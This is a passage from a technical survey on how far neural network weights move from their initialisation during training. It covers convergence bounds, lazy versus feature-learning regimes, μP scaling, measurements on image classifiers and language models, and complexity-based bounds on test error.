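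*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) made the largest early improvement. It proved that gradient descent converges to a nearby exact fit once the square root of the number of weights exceeds $n$, or roughly $m > n^2/d$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions. For 100 inputs in 100 dimensions, that is about 100 units, ignoring constants, instead of $10^{13}$. The main results are for smooth activation functions, but the paper also covers ReLU. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) gives a requirement of order $n^3$ for ReLU, up to logarithms, and notes that the kink at zero means larger widths are likely to be needed.

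Changing the initialisation also helps. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) starts the hidden units in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so the pairs cancel and the network's initial output is exactly zero. Large starting weights then make switching rarer without adding to the initial error.

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) tracks only the output of the last hidden layer, so it doesn't need to count switches. For deep ReLU networks, the proof then requires only one wide layer, with width linear, quadratic or cubic in $n$ depending on the initialisation, rather than width of order $n^8$ in every hidden layer.

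Classification needs even less width, because the network doesn't have to fit exact values. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) replaces $\lambda_0$ with the margin by which the limiting kernel separates the two classes. The width then only has to exceed a power of $\log n$, along with similar terms for the target error and failure probability. With squared loss, a very small network can also suffice if the inputs are nearly at right angles. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves convergence with about $\log n$ units when the input dimension is of order $n^2$.

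### The total distance depends on the labels

If each of $m$ units moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, the squared distances add up to a constant. The per-unit bound therefore implies that the whole layer's distance from initialisation is at most $4\sqrt n\,\|e_0\|/\lambda_0$ at any width. The Jacobian theorem gives a better bound because it divides by $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ instead of $\lambda_0$, but that bound is still the same for all label vectors of the same length.

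An almost constant kernel allows a much sharper estimate. The outputs on the training inputs are then almost linear in the weights, so the exact formula for linear models, $r^2 = e_0^\top G^{-1}e_0$, applies approximately with $H$ in place of $G$. If $\tau$ is small, the starting outputs are near zero and the initial residual is close to the label vector $y$. This gives

$$r \approx \sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$$

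Arora and colleagues obtained the same formula by summing the steps of the linear approximation, which form a geometric series. For the real network they proved an upper bound with two extra terms. The first is of order $n\tau/(\lambda_0\delta)$ and comes from the nonzero starting outputs. The second comes from units that switch, and is a polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$ divided by $m^{1/4}\tau^{1/2}$. Reducing the scale $\tau$ of the starting weights shrinks the first term but increases the second, because more units start close to their switching point. The width $m$ must therefore grow as $\tau$ shrinks.

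With 100 inputs at right angles to each other and labels of $\pm1$, the formula gives $r^2 = 200$, so the root-mean-square movement per unit is about $14/\sqrt m$. If the network's output starts at zero, the general per-unit bound is $800/\sqrt m$. Both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ as the network gets wider, but the bound is more than 50 times the root-mean-square movement.

To see how the labels matter, write $v_i$ for the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\lambda_i$ for its eigenvalues. Then

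$$y^\top H^{-1}y = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The weights must move farther to fit the part of the labels along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue than the part along one with a large eigenvalue. For two inputs with an inner product of 0.9, the kernel matrix has diagonal entries of 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.385. The eigenvector with equal values for the two inputs has an eigenvalue of 0.885, and the one with opposite values has an eigenvalue of 0.115.

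| Labels of the two inputs | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| +1 and −1 | 17.5 | 4.2 |

The two inputs activate mostly the same units, so a change that raises one output also raises the other. This helps if the labels agree, but if they differ, gradient descent can only use the small difference between the two gradients and has to move much farther along it.

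Random labels, unlike real ones, don't tend to agree on similar inputs. For independent random signs, each $(v_i\cdot y)^2$ averages 1, so the squared distance averages $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues sum to $n/2$, because each diagonal entry of $H$ is ½, and $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$ is smallest when they are all equal. The squared distance for random labels therefore averages at least $2n$. Arora and colleagues proved that if the labels instead follow a linear function $\beta\cdot x$, the distance $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most $3\|\beta\|$, however many examples there are.

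They also computed the eigenvectors for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images each. The eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels lay mainly along the leading eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Random labels therefore take longer to fit, because each step multiplies the error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. The difference in alignment also enters their bound on test error, but it depends on the inputs being correlated. If the inputs are all orthogonal, the eigenvalues are equal, and the squared distance is exactly $2n$ for every labelling with $\pm1$.

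### Multiplying the output

The distance depends on the chosen factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network. If the output is multiplied by $s$ and still starts at zero, every gradient is $s$ times larger, the kernel is $s^2$ times larger, and $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is $s$ times smaller.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this works for almost any differentiable model. When $s$ is large, the weights move a distance of order $1/s$, and training enters the lazy regime, in which the model behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation. Their criterion compares how much a gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the model's derivatives. For squared loss and a model $h$, training is lazy if

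$$\|h(w_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

where $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying $h$ by $s$ multiplies the fraction by $s/s^2 = 1/s$. The first factor stays the same if the starting output is zero.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the effect. Let its output be $s(w^2-1)$, with a starting weight of 1 and a label of 3. The model fits the label exactly at $w = \sqrt{1+3/s}$.

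| Output factor $s$ | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 1 | 0.140 | 0.0149 |
| Distance in the linear approximation | 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.0150 |

The output changes by 3 in every column. With a factor of 100, the weight moves so little that the curve is almost straight over that distance, so training is lazy even though the model is not wide.

In practice, the network's initial output has to be subtracted so that multiplying by $s$ doesn't also multiply the initial error. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) does this and divides the learning rate by $s^2$, which keeps the initial training speed the same for every $s$.

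Chizat and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks train in the lazy regime. They trained convolutional networks, which are standard for images, on CIFAR-10. As they raised the output factor, test accuracy dropped and then levelled off. With widened networks and a factor of 10 million, VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy, compared with 89.7% under standard training, and a ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. However, the lazy networks also reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on the training images, because their kernels had many very small eigenvalues. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of small movement from the effect of failing to fit the data. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the standard networks were in the lazy regime.

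### A constant movement per unit

If the factor is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the output is an average over the hidden units. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, and the training inputs have length 1, so a unit that moves by some distance changes the output by at most $1/m$ times that distance. Changing an output by 1 therefore requires the units to move by at least 1 on average, which makes $r^2$ at least $m$. With the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the same argument only requires an average movement of at least $1/\sqrt m$, which makes $r^2$ at least 1.

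| Least movement that changes an output by 1 | $m$ = 1,024 | $m$ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per unit, with factor $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Total distance, with factor $1/\sqrt m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average per unit, with factor $1/m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total distance, with factor $1/m$ | 32 | 64 |

The kernel formula gives the same growth. Chizat and colleagues found that the kernel scales as $m\,s(m)^2$ when the output is multiplied by a factor $s(m)$. For an averaged output, $s(m) = 1/m$, so the kernel scales as $1/m$ and $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is proportional to $m$. But the formula assumes that few units switch, which fails when each unit moves about as far as the length of its starting weights. The lower bounds in the table don't need that assumption.

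Chizat and colleagues also showed that two-layer networks become lazy as they get wider whenever $m\,s(m)$ goes to infinity. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ satisfies this condition and $1/m$ just fails to. With $1/m$, training approaches the mean-field limit, in which a differential equation describes how the whole population of units moves. They compared the two scalings on data generated by a network with three hidden units. With $1/\sqrt m$, test error rose as the width grew, while with $1/m$ it stayed close to zero.

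### Input and hidden layers in deep networks

In a deep network, each layer can have its own initial scale and learning rate. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) describes how these should vary with width to allow feature learning, in which the hidden values change noticeably without blowing up. A vector of $m$ values, each around 1 in size, has a length of about $\sqrt m$, so a matrix that maps $n_{\text{in}}$ such values to $n_{\text{out}}$ has to stretch its input by about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$. The paper's condition is that the initial weight matrix and each update should both have a spectral norm of this order. This is equivalent to the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of scaling rules that practitioners use to transfer settings tuned on small models to large ones.

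The spectral norm determines the Frobenius norm once the rank is known. The gradient from one example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one and its two norms are equal. In a random square matrix, the Frobenius norm is larger than the spectral norm by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. Yang and colleagues found that updates stay close to low rank even with large batches. In a layer of width 300, the squared ratio of the two norms stayed below 10, while the maximum possible is 300. The scalings below are for a network with $d$ inputs and one output, and they leave out constants.

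| Layer | Initial Frobenius norm | Frobenius norm of an update | Spectral norm of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, $m \times d$ | $\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt{m/d}$ | $\sqrt{m/d}$ |
| Hidden, $m \times m$ | $\sqrt m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output, $1 \times m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |

If the number of steps doesn't depend on width and the updates don't cancel each other out, the distance from initialisation follows the same pattern. Making the network four times as wide doubles the distance in the input layer, leaves it the same in the hidden layers and halves it in the output layer. The squared distance for the whole network therefore grows with the width $m$, almost entirely because of the input layer.

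Under μP, a hidden layer moves a constant distance as width grows, but training isn't lazy. The update is of order $1/\sqrt m$ relative to the layer's initial Frobenius norm but of order 1 relative to its initial spectral norm, and it acts in the directions of the layer's input vectors. Yang and colleagues checked this by training three-layer networks of widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Under μP, the relative change in the hidden matrix stayed about the same at every width when measured in spectral norm, but could fall with width when measured in Frobenius norm. The relative change in the hidden values also stayed steady. Under the neural tangent parametrisation, which leads to lazy training, the relative change in the matrix, measured in spectral norm, and the change in the hidden values both fell as $1/\sqrt m$. They concluded that the common claim that the weights of wide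 networks don't move depends on the choice of norm.

These scalings may not fully carry over to a complete training run. *Extending μP* (2026), which applies the condition to other optimisers, lists as a limitation its assumption that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that μP guarantees the right spectral norms across widths, but not necessarily throughout training. The distance after a very long run could therefore scale differently.

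Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, extended the condition to networks that also get deeper. They considered residual networks, in which each of $L$ blocks adds a correction to its input. If a block multiplies its input by two weight matrices and a fixed factor, the product of that factor and the two matrices' norms should be of order $1/L$. The product should also be of this order when the norm of a matrix's update replaces the norm of the matrix itself, for either matrix or both. In their experiments on language models similar to GPT-2, training under this rule was stable, and settings transferred reliably from small models to large ones. Standard scaling often led to unstable training, poor transfer or both.

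### Gradient descent or parametrisation?

The condition of Zheng and colleagues restricts only products, so it does not determine the distance. If the fixed factor is $1/L$ and every update has norm 1 and low rank, the squared updates over $2L$ matrices sum to about $2L$. If each matrix instead absorbs a factor of $1/\sqrt L$, the network computes the same function, but the sum is about 2.

The two-layer network has the same ambiguity. Because ReLU satisfies $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$,

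$$\frac1m\sum_j a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\,\phi\!\left(\frac{w_j}{\sqrt m}\cdot x\right)$$

The network on the right has weights $w_j/\sqrt m$. If its learning rate is $m$ times smaller than the left network's, the two networks compute exactly the same function at every step of gradient descent. But at width 4,096, a distance of 64 on the left is a distance of 1 on the right.

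On the right, $r$ can stay constant as the network gets wider, as in Arora and colleagues' theorem, but here training is not lazy. The difference is that the starting weights now have standard deviation $\tau/\sqrt m$. This adds a factor of $m$ to the right-hand side of the width requirement, so widening the network no longer helps to satisfy it. Dividing $r$ by the norm of the starting weights would distinguish the two cases, but for the hidden layers of a deep network even that ratio can shrink while the hidden values change substantially.

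So small movement is partly due to gradient descent, which in these settings moves the weights little farther than fitting the labels requires. That distance, and whether it shrinks or grows with width, depends on the parametrisation. Distances for true and random labels can be compared within one architecture with fixed scaling rules, because the same scale factors apply to both. Comparing different widths also requires stating how the initial weights, output factor and learning rates change with $m$.

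## How far do trained networks move in experiments?

The first measurements of distance from initialisation date from 2017 to 2019 and were made on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. These were trained with SGD, mostly until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Similar measurements on language models are recent and few.

### Width and label noise

Nagarajan and Kolter trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers and varying widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using batches of 64 examples. They stopped each run by a fixed rule because, under cross-entropy, the distance keeps growing as long as training continues. With cross-entropy on MNIST, they stopped once at least 99% of the training images had a margin of 10 or more, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An image with that margin has a loss of at most 0.0004.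 With squared loss, they stopped at a target loss, such as 0.001 on MNIST or 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

For most widths, the distance from initialisation stayed flat or fell as the networks got wider. At very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the width. The distance also grew with the share of training labels that were random, and this effect was stronger on larger training sets. The kernel formula $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ also predicts this increase, since random labels put more weight on eigenvectors of $H$ with small eigenvalues.

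Some runs, including the squared-loss runs with noisy labels, stopped when the loss had fallen to about 10% of its initial value. Most of the distance needed for an exact fit can remain at that point. Suppose the initial residual has length 1, with 90% of its squared length along an eigenvector of the tangent kernel with eigenvalue 1 and 10% along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01. When the loss reaches 10%, gradient descent has removed nearly all of the first component and very little of the second, and the weights have moved 0.9. An exact fit requires a distance of 3.3. These runs therefore probably understate how far the weights must move to fit noise completely. The cross-entropy runs, which had the stricter stopping rule, also moved farther with noisier labels.

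Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of 13 widths, from 8 to 32,768 units, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), whichever came first. The hidden layer's distance from initialisation fell as the width $m$ grew, because the distance per unit shrank faster than $1/\sqrt m$, the rate that would have kept the total constant.

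The direction of each unit's incoming weights also changed less in wide networks. The trained weights were almost at right angles to the initial ones in narrow networks and almost aligned with them in wide networks. For example, a weight vector of length 1 that moves a distance of 5 at right angles to its initial direction turns by 79°, while one that moves only 0.1 turns by 6°.

Their explanation is that a very wide random hidden layer already contains almost any feature the task needs, so training mainly has to select among them by adjusting the output weights. A rough calculation with the tangent kernel agrees. Under standard initialisation, the output weights start at a size of order $1/\sqrt m$. The output layer's contribution to the kernel is a sum over $m$ hidden values, so it grows with $m$, while the hidden layer's contribution stays about constant. If the network remains nearly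 linear in its weights, the output layer then moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ and the hidden layer only $1/m$. So the fall in distance with width may come largely from how standard initialisation divides learning between the layers.

In the measured networks, the norm of the output layer fell only slightly as width increased. This norm is close to the layer's distance from initialisation. The rough calculation predicts a larger fall in that distance, so the linear approximation can't fully explain the measurements.

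### Training time, batch size and learning rate

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, measured the distance from initialisation during training, mostly for ResNet44, a 44-layer convolutional network. Before the learning rate dropped, the distance grew in proportion to $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This held for every batch size, but the slope was steepest for batches of 128.

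One proposed model treats SGD as a random walk over a rugged loss surface. On a flat surface, a random walk is about $\sqrt t$ from its start after $t$ steps. On the rugged surface, suppose that getting a distance $d$ away means crossing barriers of height proportional to $d$, and that crossing a barrier takes a time exponential in its height. The number of steps needed to reach $d$ is then exponential in $d$, so the distance grows as $\log t$. Estimates of how the loss varies between points in weight space were consistent with this model. However, gradient descent on logistic loss with separable data also gives logarithmic growth, without noise or barriers, so logarithmic growth alone does not establish the cause.

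Hoffer and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs with every batch size, so the runs with small batches took more steps and ended farther from initialisation. For 50,000 images, 100 epochs take about 39,000 steps with batches of 128 and 1,200 with batches of 4,096. The logarithms of these numbers differ by a factor of 1.5. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites an earlier finding that small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times farther from initialisation than large-batch ones. If distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the number of steps alone can't account for a ratio that large, and the size of the steps must matter too.

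With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the variance of the noise in a step is proportional to $\eta^2/B$. To keep this variance constant, Hoffer and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a batch 32 times larger has a learning rate 5.7 times higher. They also computed the network's normalisation statistics over small groups of examples within each large batch. With both changes, the slopes for different batch sizes became more alike.

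A higher learning rate also increases the distance at a fixed batch size. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) found this in classifiers on several image datasets while studying the training loss along the straight line from $W_0$ to $W$. The loss consistently fell along the whole line in networks that had moved a short distance. Networks that had moved farther were more likely to have a bump, a stretch where the loss rises. With SGD and batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, none of 24 networks had a bump at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 83% at a learning rate of 1.

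Distance does not fully determine whether a bump appears, though. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) found one at a learning rate of 0.01 but none at 0.1, where the network moved farther.

Lucas and colleagues also found larger distances with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones. In the earlier linear problem with the single example $(3,4)$, gradient descent moved a distance of 1.40, from $(1,0)$ to the nearest exact fit at $(1.84, 1.12)$. Adam would move both weights by the same amount, because their gradients keep the same ratio throughout, and end at $(2,1)$, a distance of 1.41 from the start.

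The difference can be much larger when the gradients are uneven. For an input with one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 0.1, and an initial residual of 10, gradient descent moves a distance of 1.0, nearly all of it in the first weight. Equal steps reach the same fit by moving each of the 101 weights by 0.5, a total distance of 5.0. Lucas and colleagues saw something similar when they switched from SGD to Adam partway through training. The final distance was large no matter when they switched, but the training loss did not spike significantly.

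### Which layers needed to move?

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested whether a layer's movement matters to the trained network. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and left the others as trained. Resetting the first layer severely damaged the network's performance, while resetting any other layer had little effect. They also measured each layer's distance from initialisation, adjusted for its number of weights, and found no obvious relation between this distance and the damage from resetting the layer.

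Resetting any one layer to fresh random weights, instead of its initial ones, reduced accuracy to chance. The other trained layers evidently depended on the particular random weights that layer started with, which is a good reason to measure distance from $W_0$ rather than from a typical random network.

Larger networks gave similar results. In a ResNet with 152 layers, resetting a single residual block other than the first in each stage raised the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. Resetting all the apparently unimportant layers together badly harmed performance, but Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset about half the layers at once with much less harm if they chose the group carefully. So part of the measured distance is unnecessary for the trained network's performance, but testing one layer at a time overstates how much.

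### The same function at different distances

A ReLU unit computes $v\,\phi(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is its vector of incoming weights and $v$ its outgoing weight. Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every $x$. Such rescaling affects the network's distance from initialisation. It can also make the curvature of the loss arbitrarily large, and Hoffer and colleagues mention it in that context.

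Suppose a unit starts at $u = (1,0)$ and $v = 1$:

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1.9 |
| The same unit, rescaled | (12, 16) | 0.2 | 19.4 |

The networks in both rows compute the same function, with the same training error, test error and margins. Distance from initialisation is therefore a property of the weights, and anyone who claims that it measures the function's complexity has to specify which of the equivalent sets of weights they mean.

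Gradient descent does settle this choice if its steps are very small. Because the loss is the same for all rescaled versions, its derivative with respect to the scale factor is zero, which gives

$$u\cdot\nabla_u\mathcal{L} = v\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v}$$

The two sides determine how fast $\|u\|^2$ and $v^2$ change, so the difference $\|u\|^2 - v^2$ stays constant throughout training. In the example, it is 0 both at the start and for the trained unit, but 399.96 for the rescaled one. Very small gradient steps from this start could therefore never reach the rescaled unit in the second row. This makes distances from runs with the same initialisation and optimiser easier to compare than the table suggests. Large steps and Adam don't preserve the difference exactly.

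Normalisation layers introduce a similar freedom. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the input of each hidden unit to a standard mean and variance over the batch. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights $w$ by 10 then has practically no effect, even without a change to the outgoing weights. The gradient has no component along $w$, since lengthening $w$ does not change the loss. By Pythagoras, every plain gradient step makes the vector longer:

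$$\|w_{k+1}\|^2 = \|w_k\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\|^2$$

The gradient also shrinks in proportion to $1/\|w\|$ as $w$ lengthens. If the noise in SGD otherwise keeps the gradient from vanishing, $\|w\|$ eventually grows about as $t^{1/4}$. This growth adds to the distance from initialisation but has no effect on the outputs.

### Language models and adaptive optimisers

Current language models are transformers, a type of network with normalisation layers, and developers usually train them with Adam or a related optimiser. Few studies report how far these models move from initialisation. The most direct measurements come from *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares three optimisers on LLaMA-type models trained on C4, a large collection of web text: Adam, ordinary SGD with momentum, and a version of SGD that uses much higher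 learning rates and limits unusually large updates.

| | Distance, 130 million weights | Distance, 350 million weights | Validation loss, 130 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,300 | 2,700 | 3.11 |
| Ordinary SGD | 34 | 62 | 5.07 |
| SGD with a high learning rate | 390 | 950 | 3.24 |

For the smaller model, Adam's distance is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 0.11 per weight. Such weights often start with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If these models' weights did, a typical weight moved by nearly six times its initial size, and the model did not stay near its initialisation in any ordinary sense. The main runs did not use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so nothing directly opposed the growth that normalisation allows.

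Ordinary SGD stayed close to its initialisation because its updates were about a hundred times smaller than Adam's, and a higher learning rate made training diverge. The small updates also slowed its learning. All three methods ran for the same number of steps, whereas the earlier image experiments mostly stopped at a given loss or margin. When Glentis and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.5 to 100, the distance grew elevenfold and the loss came close to Adam's. The distance was still less than a third of Adam's, so two models with similar losses can end up at very different distances from the same kind of initialisation.

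The distance roughly doubled between the two model sizes, but the larger model also trained on three times as much text, so the increase can't be attributed to size alone. For a model with a billion weights, Glentis and colleagues added up the distances that the separate weight arrays moved, which gives a larger number than the distance for the whole network. By that measure, Adam moved the weights 116 times as far as ordinary SGD did.

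With weight decay, the training settings can determine much of the distance. Suppose that each step shrinks a weight matrix by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds an update of length $\eta U$ at right angles to it. The norm settles where the two effects cancel:

$$R \approx U\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

The initial norm does not appear in this formula. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in a model with 1.2 billion weights trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The norms of its attention matrices rose while the learning rate warmed up and fell when it decayed. If the final weights point in a direction unrelated to $W_0$, then $r^2 \approx R^2 + \|W_0\|^2$. The distance then depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the initial scale, and would be similar for true and random labels.

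*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) compared optimisers across a range of initial weight scales. Adam brought the final norms into a common range even without weight decay, as did AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. SGD mostly preserved the differences in scale. The study uses the final norm to assess what the network retains from its initialisation, not to measure distance. But by the triangle inequality, the distance $r$ is at least the difference between the initial and final norms, so a network that starts far above the common range and ends within it must have a large $r$ whatever it learns.

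*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) provides a less direct measurement, from transformers trained first on artificial grammars, music or other structured data and then on language. For several of these kinds of data, the attention matrices had a relative shift of about 0.34 during the language stage, less than in models that began that stage with random weights. This measures how far additional training moves an already trained network.

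In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) tracked whether weights kept their initial signs. In a transformer language model, the share that had changed sign typically stayed well below one half throughout training. Among models with about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger ones.

This persistence limits random displacement but not growth in a weight's magnitude. If every weight received an independent random displacement as large as the initial standard deviation, a quarter of the signs would flip, and about 45% would flip if the displacements were six times as large. But a weight that grows from 0.02 to 0.5 keeps its sign while moving 24 times its initial size. Sakai and Ichikawa show that a trained transformer retains much of its random start, and it can do so even when it has moved far from that start.

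## How does a small distance limit what a network can fit?

A measured distance gives a guarantee about test error only if the ball of that radius around the starting weights has small capacity. For a network that is nearly linear in its weights, a few lines of algebra are enough to bound that capacity.

### The ball in the linear approximation

Near its starting weights $w_0$, a network with one output is approximately

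$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + g(x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $w_0$. The Rademacher complexity of all the networks within distance $r$ is then

$$\hat R = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w-w_0\|\le r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big[f_{w_0}(x_i) + g(x_i)\cdot(w-w_0)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the same for every network in the ball, so it comes out of the supremum, and its average over the random signs is zero. The starting function therefore adds nothing to the complexity, however complicated it is. What remains is the inner product of the displacement $w-w_0$ with a signed sum of gradients. It is largest when the displacement has length $r$ and points along that sum, which gives

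$$\hat R = \frac rn\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i g(x_i)\Big\| \le \frac rn\sqrt{\sum_i\|g(x_i)\|^2} \le \frac{rG}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $G$ is the length of the longest gradient. The first inequality holds because an average length is at most the root of the average squared length, and the cross terms in the squared length contain products $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ that average to zero. If all the gradients pointed the same way and had the same sign, their sum could be $nG$ long. Random signs reduce this to about $\sqrt n\,G$, and dividing by $n$ gives the factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound, where the number of weights doesn't appear.

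In the two-layer ReLU network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and fixed output weights of $\pm1$, the squared length of the gradient at an input of length 1 is the fraction of units active on that input. This fraction is about ½, so $\hat R$ is at most about $r/\sqrt{2n}$.

This inequality limits how many arbitrary labels the ball can fit. If the ball contained an exact fit for every $\pm1$ labelling of the $n$ inputs, its complexity would be at least 1, so $n$ could be at most $r^2/2$. A ball of radius 10 can therefore fit every labelling of at most 50 inputs, at any width where the approximation holds. The ball reaches this limit when the inputs are at right angles to each other, because the distance needed for any labelling is then $\sqrt{2n}$, which is 10 for 50 inputs.

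### From distance to test error

Arora and colleagues turned this calculation into a bound on test error. They used a loss between 0 and 1 that is zero when the output equals the label and changes no faster than the output does. For such a loss, a standard theorem bounds the generalisation gap by $2\hat R + 3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. In the lazy regime, gradient descent moves the weights about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, where $H$ is the tangent kernel. Using this as the radius makes $2\hat R$ equal to $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$. Their theorem is

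$$\text{test loss} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. With labels of $\pm1$, the right side also bounds the error rate, because an output with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from its label. The kernel is the one for infinite width, so anyone can compute the main term from the training data without training a network.

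The linear calculation leaves out the fact that the radius depends on the labels. The proof handles this by covering a list of radii in advance, here the whole numbers. Rounding the radius up to the next whole number adds at most $1/\sqrt{2n}$ to the complexity.

ReLU units can also switch on or off, which adds error to the linear approximation. If no unit moves more than $R$, then on average at most a fraction $0.8R/\tau$ of the units can switch for a given input, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Each unit that switches adds at most $2R/\sqrt m$ to the error, so the total is at most about $1.6R^2\sqrt m/\tau$ on average. Since $R$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, this total also shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

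The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The smallest eigenvalue of $H$ must be at least $\lambda_0 > 0$, with high probability over the training inputs.
- The scale $\tau$ must be at most of order $\lambda_0\delta/n$, so that the starting outputs are negligible.
- The width must be at least $1/\tau^2$ times a polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$.
- Gradient descent must run for at least order $\log(n/\delta)/(\eta\lambda_0)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size.

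The bound is independent of width only above the required width, which is very large. The earlier condition for convergence alone requires a width of at least order $n^6/\tau^2$. With $\tau$ as small as the theorem needs, this becomes at least order $n^8$, or $10^{32}$ units for 10,000 examples.

### True and random labels

Arora and colleagues tested the main term, $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$, on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 held-out images from each dataset. Their network had 10,000 hidden units and $\tau = 0.01$, and they trained the hidden layer with full gradient descent until the loss converged. They replaced a chosen share of both the training and held-out labels with random ones.

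Random labels gave a much larger value than true labels. The value rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend in test error. This network was far too narrow for the theorem, and its starting weights were probably too large, since $\lambda_0$ is at most ½ and so $\lambda_0/n$ is at most 0.00005. The agreement with test error is therefore evidence that the quantity is informative even when the proof's conditions don't hold.

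Following the trend is easier than giving a useful value, though. Suppose that a share $s$ of the labels is random. Each label then has a mean of $1-s$ times the true label and a variance of $1-(1-s)^2$. The variance alone adds $\big(1-(1-s)^2\big)\sum_i1/\lambda_i$ to the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. The sum is at least $2n$, as in the earlier calculation for random labels. This puts a floor under the bound for any set of images:

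| Share of random labels | Lowest achievable test error | Least root-mean-square value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.73 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

Once more than about 13% of the labels are random, the bound is typically vacuous, even though a good classifier could still have a 7% error rate.

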